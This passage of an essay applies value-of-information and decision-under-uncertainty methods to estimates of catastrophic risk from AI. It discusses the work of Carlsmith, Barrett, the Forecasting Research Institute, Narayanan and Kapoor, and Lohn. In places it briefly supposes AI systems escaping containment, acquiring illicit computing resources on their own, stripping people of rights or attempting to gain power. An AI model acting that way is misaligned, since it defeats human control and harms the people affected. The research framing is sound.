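In May 2022, about a year after publishing his report, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen from about 5% to above 10%. He didn't say which steps had changed. Greater confidence that people will build powerful AI can't easily explain the rise, since setting the first two steps to 100% gives only 9.9%. He must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the last four steps, unless he had also begun to give more weight to catastrophes outside the six.

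Doubling the estimate doubles the benefit of any measure that removes a fixed share of the risk. In the running example, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth 5.1 units on his old estimate and at least 10 on the new one, so the revision makes such a measure worth taking if it costs between 5.1 and 10 units. The cheap and middle measures were already worth taking. The expensive one remains unsettled because "above 10%" could mean 12% or 40%.

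The revision also affects some of the larger choices, if their thresholds cover the same event and period as his estimate. In the earlier example of a race against a rival, slowing down was worthwhile above a risk of 10%, so the revision would change the better choice from racing to slowing down. If the rival's haste cancels half the benefit, the threshold is 20% and the new figure isn't precise enough to decide. In Jones's model of growth, someone with a risk aversion of 1.5 would have deployed the AI at a 5% risk and should now refuse, while someone with a risk aversion of 1 should deploy it unless the new figure is above about a third.

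The revision matters less for the size of a safety budget, because in Jones's spending model a government that plans for a 5% risk when the true risk is 10% still gets about four-fifths of the possible gain.

Carlsmith had written in the original report that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, so his 5% estimate was never a firm reason to reject a measure that cost 7 units.

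## What a better estimate is worth

A government that doesn't know which of its two advisers is right could pay for research before it chooses. The case for doing so depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision.

*The Value of Information in War* gives a simple example. There is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so going out without an umbrella means an expected loss of $50. If an umbrella costs $20, the suit's owner should buy one. With a perfect weather forecast, the owner would buy one only when rain was coming, and would spend $2 on average instead of $20. The forecast is therefore worth $18, which is the value of perfect information.

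Suppose a forecaster is right on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry days. An owner who follows the forecast buys an umbrella 26% of the time and loses the suit 2% of the time, when the forecaster wrongly predicts dry weather. The average cost is $15.20, which is $4.80 less than always buying an umbrella. This saving is the value of imperfect information. If an umbrella costs only $5, the same forecast is worth nothing. After a forecast of dry weather there is still a 2.7% chance of rain, so going without an umbrella has an expected loss of $13.50, and the owner should buy one whatever the forecast.

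The statisticians Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out the general method for valuing information in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and the engineer Ronald Howard published his "information value theory" in 1966. *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* (2016) retells Howard's example of a construction company bidding for a government contract, which goes to the lowest bidder. The problem is how much the company should pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid.

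Suppose the company's own cost is equally likely to be anything up to $100 million, and the lowest rival bid anything up to $200 million. Without more information, its best bid is $125 million, for an expected profit of about $28 million. If it knew the rival's bid, it could bid just below it whenever that was profitable, and would expect to make about $56 million. A spy who learned the rival's bid would therefore be worth about $28 million. An accountant who worked out the company's exact cost would be worth only about $1 million, even though the company is very unsure of its cost too, because knowing the cost changes the bid much less.

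### Learning which adviser is right

Suppose the government thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right, and is considering the middle measure, which has a threshold of 1%. Adopting it now gains 19 units if the risk is 20% and loses 0.88 if it is 0.12%, an average gain of 9.06. If the government could first find out which adviser was right, it would adopt the measure only if the risk was 20%, gaining 19 units half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 9.5. Learning the true risk is therefore worth 0.44 units.

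Finding out which adviser was right is worth nothing for the cheap measure, whose threshold is 0.01%, or the expensive one, whose threshold is 30%. The government would adopt the cheap measure and reject the expensive one either way.

The value also depends on what the government initially believes. It peaks at 0.84 units when the government gives the 20% adviser a 4.4% chance of being right. The average estimate is then exactly 1%, so the government is indifferent between adopting the measure and rejecting it. If the government is almost sure which adviser is right, the value falls towards zero.

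Information about a single measure can't be worth more than the measure costs. A government that would adopt the measure without the information can save at most that cost. A government that would reject it must expect a benefit smaller than the cost, and information can't increase that expected benefit. It can only help the government avoid paying when there is nothing to gain. Even knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth only 0.90 units to the government with equal credence in both advisers, slightly less than the 1 unit that the middle measure costs.

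### Studies that are sometimes wrong

Nobody can give the government perfect information. In *Value of GCR Information*, a paper on global catastrophic risks, Barrett (2017) treats the value of perfect information as an upper limit on research spending. He notes that it can't be used to predict how much a particular study will be worth.

Suppose researchers can run a study that identifies the right adviser 80% of the time. If they report that the risk is high, the government should raise its average estimate from 10.1% to 16.0%. If they report that it is low, the estimate should fall to 4.1%. Both figures are above 1%, so the government should adopt the middle measure either way, and the study is worth nothing to it.

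Evidence would change the choice only if it were at least about 22 times as likely with a risk of 0.12% as with a risk of 20%. A study that was equally accurate in both cases would have to be right about 96% of the time to change it. One that was right 99% of the time would be worth 0.34 units.

The next table shows what perfect information and the 80% study are worth at different starting beliefs. It includes the measure from the previous section that costs 5 units and has a threshold of 5%.

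| Chance that the 20% adviser is right | Average estimate | Perfect information, 1-unit measure | 80% study, 1-unit measure | Perfect information, 5-unit measure | 80% study, 5-unit measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.19 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 4.4% | 1.0% | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.79 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.66 | 0 | 3.66 | 2.18 |
| 50% | 10.1% | 0.44 | 0 | 2.44 | 0.45 |
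| 90% | 18.0% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

The 80% study can change the choice about the 1-unit measure only if the government's average estimate is between about 0.35% and 3.2%, the same kind of range in which Pauker and Kassirer advise doctors to test. A government that accepts the Metaculus users' figure of about 3% is just inside the range, and one that accepts the AI researchers' median of 10% is well outside it.

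Studies that are worthless alone can be valuable together. Three independent studies, each right 80% of the time, would favour the low risk by 64 to 1 if all three supported it, which is enough to reverse the choice. The set is worth about 0.15 units to a government that starts with equal credence in both advisers, but a funder who judged each study separately would pay for none. Studies of AI risk often share data and assumptions, though, and three that have the same errors are worth little more than one.

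### Waiting for the answer

Research takes time, and a measure that starts later may achieve less. Suppose that waiting for perfect information loses a tenth of the middle measure's benefit. If the risk turns out to be 20%, the government gains 17 units instead of 19, and if it turns out to be 0.12%, the government does nothing. The average is 8.5 units, less than the 9.06 from acting now, because on average the information adds 0.44 units and the delay loses 1.

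Waiting would be worthwhile if the delay destroyed less than about 4.4% of the benefit. Even if the delay destroyed a tenth of the benefit, waiting would be worthwhile if the government gave the 20% adviser less than about a 31% chance of being right, because the information would then be more likely to stop it from wasting money on the measure. For the 5-unit measure, where a mistake wastes more money, waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay destroys less than about 24% of the benefit. A government that would otherwise reject a measure loses nothing by waiting, so it only has to decide whether the research is worth its price.

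The government can sometimes act while it learns. If the middle measure's costs and benefits arrive evenly over ten years and the government can cancel it for free, it can start now and stop after a year if research shows that the risk is low. This gains about 9.46 units on average, almost as much as having perfect information immediately. This approach doesn't work for a measure whose full cost comes at the start.

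### Another meaning of "value of information"

The Forecasting Research Institute also measures the "value of information", but it means the expected change in someone's belief, whether or not the change affects a decision. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when someone is certain and reaches its maximum, 1 bit, at a probability of 50%. For a probability x, the entropy is

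H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

Suppose someone's estimate of the catastrophe is p, and a question has a probability q of resolving "yes". The estimate will then become p₁ if the answer is yes and p₀ if it is no. The value of the question is the expected fall in entropy:

H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀)

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CruxBench* that this equals the expected relative entropy, a standard measure of how far the later belief is from the earlier one. The formula accounts for how likely each answer is, so a question that would transform someone's view if it resolved "yes" scores badly if "yes" is almost impossible. The institute usually reports the result as a percentage of the maximum, which is the amount the person would learn by finding out for certain whether the catastrophe happens.

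*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on an adversarial collaboration between skeptics and people concerned about AI risk. Two of its examples show how this measure differs from the decision-maker's. In both, the question has a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A concerned person's estimate of 25% would fall to 6.2% after a yes and rise to 29.7% after a no. A skeptic's estimate of 1% would rise to 3.37% after a yes and fall to 0.41% after a no. By the formula, the concerned person's question scores about 5% of the maximum and the skeptic's about 9.5%.

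For the middle measure, the concerned person's question is worth nothing, because either answer leaves their estimate above the 1% threshold, at 6.2% or 29.7%. The skeptic's question is worth about 0.47 units, because the skeptic starts at the threshold and the answer determines whether to take the measure. The two questions' entropy scores differ by a factor of two, but only the skeptic's question has any value for this decision.

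The entropy score also doesn't take the decision into account. Learning which of the government's advisers is right would score about 22% of the maximum for each of the three measures, although the answer is worth 0.44 units for one measure and nothing for the other two. This is a problem when a funder treats a high score as a reason to pay for the answer, but not when the aim is to understand a disagreement or to serve many people whose decisions nobody has listed.

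### How much the best questions would change

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of finding questions with high scores. The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would shift this estimate a lot. The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise rules for resolving them. Eight forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

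The team then compared 13 of the questions, chosen after filtering, with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most users on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). The ratio was eleven for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, but this was not statistically significant.

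The highest score was 6.34% of the maximum, for a question about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual. The second highest was 3.55%, for a question about AI systems taking away people's rights by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The highest-scoring platform question, on whether an effort to align very powerful AI would succeed, scored 0.28%.

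Ninefold is a large ratio, but both numbers are small. The study that is right 80% of the time would score about 6.4%, almost the same as the best question, yet it would not change the government's choice about the middle measure if the government started with equal credence in both advisers. Some of the high-scoring questions won't resolve until 2050, far too late for a government choosing now.

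The comparison is also easier than it looks, because the platforms don't try to find questions that change people's views on extinction. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the small number of forecasters and the difficulty of the task. Participants had to estimate tiny probabilities far in the future, and they made some of their forecasts very quickly. Nobody can yet check whether they would change their minds as much as they predicted, but the team hopes to find out when the first questions resolve in 2030. The method is also expensive, and the team suggests shorter interviews with one or two questions each.

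The adversarial collaboration examined how much the answer to a question would narrow the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to the best question, about evaluators finding dangerous abilities in AI, to narrow the gap between the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Even if the higher estimate fell by the full difference, the pair would still disagree about the middle measure.

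Rosenberg and colleagues give a reason not to expect much more from any one question. If a single answer could remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. They didn't ask how participants would react to several answers at once. Those answers are probably related, and as with the three studies, a combination could matter more than its parts, or the parts could mostly repeat each other. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence.

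Language models might eventually make these questions easier to find. Dai and colleagues asked eight models to write questions that would inform 293 forecasts on the prediction market Polymarket, and measured how much the market price moved when each question resolved. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing, and the weaker models didn't beat it. More capable models wrote better questions, with a correlation of 0.90, so the method may improve quickly. But the test relied on heavily traded markets and events that resolve within months, and a question about extinction by 2100 doesn't have these advantages.

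### Valuing research without pricing a catastrophe

A calculation in units needs a figure for the loss. Barrett prefers to avoid one, because published values for preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. He assumes instead that a funder wants the most risk reduction per dollar, and asks how much the funder could pay for research and still get as good a rate as before:

value of research = E[ c_b × (Δ_a / Δ_b) − c_a ]

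Here c_b and Δ_b are the cost of the option that looks best before the research and the risk it removes, c_a and Δ_a are the same quantities for the option that looks best afterwards, and E is the expected value. If the best option before the research removes 2 points of risk for $10 billion, and the research reveals one that removes 3 points for the same price, the research is worth $5 billion. At that price, the funder would pay $15 billion in total for 3 points, the same rate as before.

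Barrett applies this to asteroids, comets and nuclear war, comparing two measures. Tracking and deflecting asteroids costs $7.5 billion, and a year's emergency food for everyone costs $1.8 trillion. Food would help after a nuclear war as well as an impact. When his simulation includes nuclear war, food is the better buy in 80% of runs, and perfect information is worth $2 billion. When it includes only asteroids and comets, tracking and deflection is the better buy in 99.9% of runs, and perfect information is worth $400 million.

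The $400 million looks too high for research that would change the choice in about one run in a thousand. Barrett says his formula can give research a positive value even when it doesn't change the best option, if the research is cheap and reduces uncertainty enough. On the usual definition, that research would be worth nothing. He presents the numbers as an illustration, and they support his general point that a funder should compare several catastrophes at once, because doing so puts more choices in doubt.

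Under his rule, a better estimate of AI risk is worth nothing to a funder who considers only AI measures, because the size of the risk doesn't affect their ranking. Research into how well each measure works could still change the ranking.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, provide a structure for this kind of calculation but don't carry it out. They list six conditions that must all hold for a system far more intelligent than people to cause a catastrophe. One is that efforts to contain the system fail. They leave out the probabilities because estimating them rigorously would take a lot more research, and they offer the model as a foundation for later decision analysis.

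*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, from the MTAIR project that Englander worked on, does include numbers. For each of Carlsmith's six steps, it fits a curve to the spread of estimates from the experts who reviewed his report. In the resulting distribution, about half of expert opinion puts the risk below 1% and about a tenth puts it above 15%. Users can change every number and add more general considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom.

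The model uses the average of this distribution for decisions and the spread as a sign of how much new information might change someone's mind. It does not calculate what that information is worth, but a rough estimate is possible. If the log odds of the risk follow a bell curve through the points above, learning the true risk would be worth about a third of a unit for the middle measure. This is an upper limit because the curve describes how much experts disagree, and no research programme is certain to find out which of them is right.

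The MTAIR team also hopes that a shared model will help people agree. It cites a dispute over old oil platforms off California. Twenty-two organisations had disagreed for decades about what to do with the platforms, until a model focused them on specific assumptions. Twenty of them then supported the same plan. AI risk is a harder case, because experts' estimates for the same step can be as far apart as 15% and 80%.

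### Is a credible estimate worth billions?

In his reply to *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*, Shulman said he would happily take credible estimates over billions of dollars for reducing the risk. The post's author was surprised that anyone would rather know for certain that P(doom) was, say, 10% than spend billions on reducing it.

The claim can be tested on the running example by converting units to dollars. Suppose the loss is $3.4 quadrillion, the earlier figure for all American lives. One unit is then $3.4 trillion, so the cheap measure costs $34 billion and the middle measure costs $3.4 trillion. For someone who gives the two advisers equal credence, learning who is right about the middle measure is worth 0.44 units, or about $1.5 trillion.

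Suppose the alternative to the estimate is $5 billion for reducing the risk. Its value depends on what is still unfunded. If the money works as well as the cheap measure, it removes about 1.5% of the risk and is worth about $5 trillion, so Shulman should take the money. If it works only as well as the middle measure, it is worth about $50 billion, and he should take the estimate. The estimate is the better choice unless the next $5 billion would bring benefits more than about 300 times its cost. That is a demanding standard, since the government package that Shulman and Thornley analysed had a benefit-cost ratio above 20 on their more favourable figures.

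His claim is stronger for choices about the direction of policy, such as whether to race. In the earlier example, slowing down was worthwhile only if the risk was above 10%. The average of the two advisers' estimates is 10.06%, almost exactly at that threshold, and learning which adviser is right is worth 4.94 units, or about $17 trillion.

These figures assume that someone is ready to act on the answer. If the government would never spend $3.4 trillion on AI safety, or would race regardless of the risk, the information is worth nothing to it. This is why Shulman's word "credible" matters. An estimate that only he believed might improve his own choices, but not those of governments and AI companies, whose choices account for most of the value.

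The author's objection also judges the information by one possible result, a finding of exactly 10%. That finding would hardly change the government's average estimate, and it would change nothing on the middle measure. The information's value comes from the chance that the finding would have been 0.12%.

The author suggested in reply that it would be more useful to know how much anyone can *change* the risk. That is right for ranking AI projects, but not always for deciding whether to fund one. Suppose the government doesn't know which adviser is right, and thinks the middle measure is equally likely to remove 1% or 50% of the risk. Learning which adviser is right is worth about 0.35 units, but learning how well the measure works is worth nothing, because at the average estimate of 10.06% the measure is worth adopting even if it removes only 1% of the risk.

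### The dispute over funding forecasting

A dispute that began in 2026 with the forum post *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* is about the same questions. The post estimates that people have put thousands of person-years into forecasting, and argues that the field still receives tens of millions of dollars a year mainly because it has become part of the culture of effective altruism and related communities. Funders sometimes defend such grants as "hits-based giving", in which a few great successes make up for many failures. The post argues that a funder who reasons this way has to stop when the successes don't arrive.

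Defenders of the field say that forecasts have influenced AI companies' safety policies and government officials, but that much of the evidence is confidential, so outsiders can't judge it. They give one public example, a tournament in which forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks. The tournament also found that progress on those benchmarks didn't explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. These results helped persuade a large funder to pay for better benchmarks.

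The value of information partly supports both sides. If a year of forecasting costs $30 million, it would pay for itself with a 1 in 50,000 chance of settling which adviser is right before the government decided on the $3.4 trillion measure. But the same reasoning would justify almost any research with a tiny chance of success, and forecasts that are right 80% of the time wouldn't change that decision. The benchmark example is better evidence because forecasts helped to change a specific decision. Funders could ask in advance which decision the forecasts would inform and what result would reverse it.

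### Quiet years and warning signs

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that waiting won't settle the disagreement over AI risk, because years without a catastrophe fit both alarming and reassuring views.

The numbers for the two advisers support this. If the 20% adviser spreads the risk evenly until 2100, at about 0.3% a year, even that adviser expects almost every year to be quiet, with no catastrophe. A government that starts with equal credence in both advisers should still give the 20% adviser a 49.3% chance of being right after ten quiet years, and 44.5% after 75. To reject the middle measure, it would need evidence of 22 to 1 against the 20% adviser, or about 1,040 quiet years on these assumptions.

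The paper goes too far when it claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not outweigh people's starting beliefs. If the danger were constant, that record would favour the low estimate by about 19 to 1. The claim is right only for someone who thinks the danger begins when AI passes some level of ability, because safe years before that point give them no evidence about the danger. Safe years are also much stronger evidence against a very alarming forecast. Someone who gives a 95% chance of catastrophe within ten years should lose much of their confidence in that forecast after ten safe ones.

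The paper's remedy is for people who disagree to choose warning signs in advance. Its example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Both sides must agree that such an event would come before a catastrophe, and they must agree on whether seeing it would raise or lower each side's estimate. Otherwise the event could widen their disagreement.

Suppose the advisers agree that a sign of this kind has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 if the risk is 20%, and a 5% chance if the risk is 0.12%. A government that initially gave the two advisers equal credence should become 92% confident that the risk is 20% if the sign appears. If it doesn't, that confidence should fall only to about 30%, and the government's average estimate of the risk to 6%. Either way it should adopt the middle measure, so the sign is worth nothing to this government. The sign's absence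 would justify rejecting the measure only if a 20% risk made the sign at least about 96% likely to appear.

A better estimate is worth more to a more skeptical government. If it gives the 20% adviser a 1% chance of being right, it should reject the middle measure at first. If the sign appears, its average estimate rises to about 2.3%, and it should adopt the measure.

The participants in the adversarial collaboration had already tried something close to this remedy. They settled on the question about evaluators finding dangerous abilities. Skeptics said they would worry more after a real demonstration, and concerned participants said they would worry less if years of progress passed without one. The groups' other favourite questions had little in common, since the concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI systems safe and the skeptics about lethal technologies and harmful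 attempts by AI to gain power. Rosenberg and colleagues had hoped to find stronger questions and have invited readers to suggest some.

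## Choosing when the estimate remains a wide range

The government's two advisers may disagree as much after the research as before it, and the government may have to choose anyway. It could average their estimates. Some critics think such estimates, averaged or not, should not guide public policy, because nobody has a sound way of producing them.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

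In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor identify three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a skeptic and argue that all three fail for extinction by AI.

Most risk estimates come from counting past cases. An insurer, for example, counts the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

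A trusted theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Scientists can use physics and nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory predicts technological progress or how governments will respond to it.

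That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation that anyone might engage in. They call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and worry that policymakers will mistake them for measurements.

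Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good track record solves the problem. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show, on a common scoring rule, that this forecaster is worse. That is a good reason to distrust someone who says 1% when the truth might be one in a million. It is a much weaker reason to distrust the adviser who says 20%, because by the same reasoning a forecaster who never went below 20% would stand out after hundreds or thousands of forecasts. The harder problem for that adviser is that track records come from questions about elections and wars, and nobody knows whether the skill carries over to AI.

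Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters lean towards high figures, since the same scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens. They add in a footnote that an uncertain forecaster scores best under such rules by reporting the mean of their uncertainty, though the median might be closer to what they "really" believe. A government needs the mean when a measure removes a fixed share of the risk, so reporting it instead of the median does no harm in that case.

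Their objection applies to public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They argue that a government must justify limiting people's freedom, and that it can't do so with beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They would therefore rule out restrictions on AI development, and they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk anyway. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

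They have kept to this position since. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, adds that even the direction of a policy's effects can be uncertain. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave many applications dependent on the same flawed models. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), which is mostly about misuse, allows that precaution is sometimes warranted but says it needs a stronger justification than responding to harm that has already occurred does.

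The 2025 essay also calls a catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 thought had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes this use of the category. The asteroid example doesn't support ignoring such risks. Waiting for better measurements made sense because they were quick and cheap. If better measurements had been impossible, a government deciding whether to prepare should have treated the 2% like a 2% chance in a lottery.

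### Hickman's and Englander's replies

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) replied that people make forecasts whether or not they use numbers, and Ezra Karger has made a similar point. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but readers will interpret the word differently. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, asks how much Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would increase the risk, and for what range of estimates their preferred policies make sense.

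One of Hickman's examples supports this argument, though Hickman may not have intended it to. In it, someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. They think such an attack has a 1% chance of happening. These three numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. The person would not have noticed the inconsistency if they had only called the risk "negligible".

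Hickman's other evidence is weaker because it comes from geopolitics, where Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works. Metaculus users made an impressive forecast of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, putting the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February 2022, about two weeks before it happened, while some news outlets were still predicting that it wouldn't.

Englander, whose procedure starts from the decision thresholds, replied in a comment under the essay on its original site, AI Snake Oil. He asked how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would increase the risk if the forecasts are unreliable. He was happy to favour policies that do well across a range of estimates, provided they also do well if the risk is high.

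He is right that unreliability weakens the case for confident inaction as much as the case for confident action. A government that rejects the middle measure because the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the risk were below that measure's 1% threshold, and it has no better evidence for a risk that low than for a risk of 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people. That is a reason to treat a licensing law differently from a research grant, but it doesn't make the risk smaller.

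### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Another response is to use more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. His alternative comes from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics for measuring how far the evidence supports a claim.

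His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You can be sure of a star on only one side in six, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have a star, because you have ruled out only two, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

Lohn represents such a judgement with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. He calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance. An expert's estimate of 25% could therefore come from many combinations of C, N and I, including the two extreme ones in this table.

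| Judgement | C | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| "25%" with no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| "25%" with almost total ignorance | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with no ignorance thinks the evidence is complete and the chance of catastrophe is one in four, while an expert with almost total ignorance has seen very little evidence, which happens to be three to one against catastrophe. Lohn notes that the concerned and skeptical participants in the study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who started at 25% and 0.1%, could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. They would then disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is and how much they don't know.

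The brief explains how a government can describe uncertainty but gives no rule for choosing. If the government uses Lohn's formula for the probability, then under both readings of 25% it should take the cheap and middle measures and reject the expensive one, whose threshold is 30%. Research might still move the estimate above 30% if the 25% comes from an expert with almost total ignorance, but an expert with no ignorance has nothing left to learn about the size of the risk.

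If the government treats Belief and Plausibility as the ends of a range, its choices depend on the amount of ignorance. With no ignorance, the range narrows to a single value, 25%, and the choices don't change. With almost total ignorance, it runs from 0.1% to 99.7%, which settles only the decision about the cheap measure. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility don't always work as limits on a probability, particularly after an analyst has combined conflicting experts.

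The formula for the probability is also questionable because it divides the ignorance in the same proportion as the known evidence. Someone who had seen only one side of the die, with a star on it, would get a 100% probability of rolling a star. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes is just as defensible. It raises the almost totally ignorant expert's probability from 25% to 49.9%, and the government should then adopt the expensive measure.

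Combining experts' estimates raises a similar problem. Lohn considers two experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20% and leave no probability for ignorance. Dempster's rule, a common method, multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, which gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 against it. The remaining 0.29 is conflict between the experts. The rule discards it and rescales the rest, so the chance of catastrophe becomes 0.03 / 0.71 = 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the experts have read the same articles, Lohn recommends pooling their odds, which gives about 17%.

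Dempster's rule leads the government to refuse the 5-unit measure, whose threshold is 5%, although both experts think the risk is at least three times that. The rule gives such a low figure because it treats each expert as a separate piece of evidence against a catastrophe. The government's two advisers know each other's arguments, so treating their views as separate evidence would be a mistake. Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give strange and inconsistent results, and he offers them mainly as a better way to communicate.

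Lohn's recommendation doesn't depend on any of these formulas. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, against one. The answers could help a government decide where to spend money on research. Lohn suggests that high ignorance may produce alarming Plausibility figures that motivate stronger action, but a government that acted on Plausibility alone would act most forcefully on the risks it knew least about.

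### Rules for choosing with a range

An older theory of choice, for people who can't settle on one number, represents uncertainty as a set or interval of probabilities, known as imprecise probability. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed versions of it, and the economist Charles Manski has argued that policy analysts should report a range when their data and credible assumptions don't support anything narrower.

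Walley explained the ends of the interval through betting. Take a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, and ignore the difficulty of collecting. Someone whose interval runs from 0.12% to 20% would buy the ticket for 12 cents or less and sell it for $20 or more. Between those prices, they would do neither.

The cheap and expensive measures need no special rule, because the whole interval lies on one side of each one's threshold. The middle measure's threshold lies inside the interval, so it does need one. The main rules for such cases use the figures below, which count a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available at that probability.

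| | Adopt the middle measure | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if the risk is 0.12% | 2.08 | 1.2 |
| Expected loss if the risk is 20% | 181 | 200 |
| Largest expected loss | 181 | 200 |
| Largest regret | 0.88 | 19 |
| Best at some probability in the interval | Yes, above 1% | Yes, below 1% |

A worst-case rule picks the option whose largest expected loss is smallest, so under that rule the government should adopt the measure. A minimax-regret rule, which Manski often uses, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, and it also favours adoption. Permissive rules accept any option that is best at some probability in the interval, so they allow the government either to adopt the measure or not.

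For a yes-or-no choice like this one, two of the rules amount to picking a single probability. Judging by the worst case gives the same answer as assuming a 20% risk, and minimizing the largest regret gives the same answer as assuming the midpoint of the interval, 10.06%. According to Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, the philosophers Adam Elga and Cian Dorr argue more generally that any rule for acting on an interval has to use some estimate from it, so the interval works like a precise probability.

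The two rules give different answers for measures whose thresholds lie between 10.06% and 20%. Suppose a measure costs 15 units and removes a tenth of the risk. Its worst case is a loss of 195 units, against 200 for doing nothing, so the worst-case rule favours it. But the government's largest possible regret is 14.88 units if it adopts the measure and 5 if it refuses, so the regret rule rejects it.

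### Objections to the rules

A worst-case rule depends entirely on the interval's upper end. If that is 20%, the rule justifies paying up to 20 units to remove a tenth of the risk. Extending the interval to include Geoffrey Irving's 50% raises the limit to 50 units, which covers the expensive measure, and including Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% raises it to almost 100. One extreme adviser can therefore decide the matter, however many others disagree. The regret rule is less sensitive to such estimates. Including Irving's moves the midpoint only to about 25%, still below the expensive measure's threshold, though including Yampolskiy's moves it to 50%.

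Judging by the worst case doesn't always favour caution about AI either. In the earlier example of a race, at a 20% risk of catastrophe, slowing down prevents 20 units of expected loss and adds 10 by helping a rival, so the worst-case rule favours slowing down. If a rival's victory might be three times as bad, slowing down could add 30, and the same rule favours racing. The result depends on which danger's worst case the analyst has examined.

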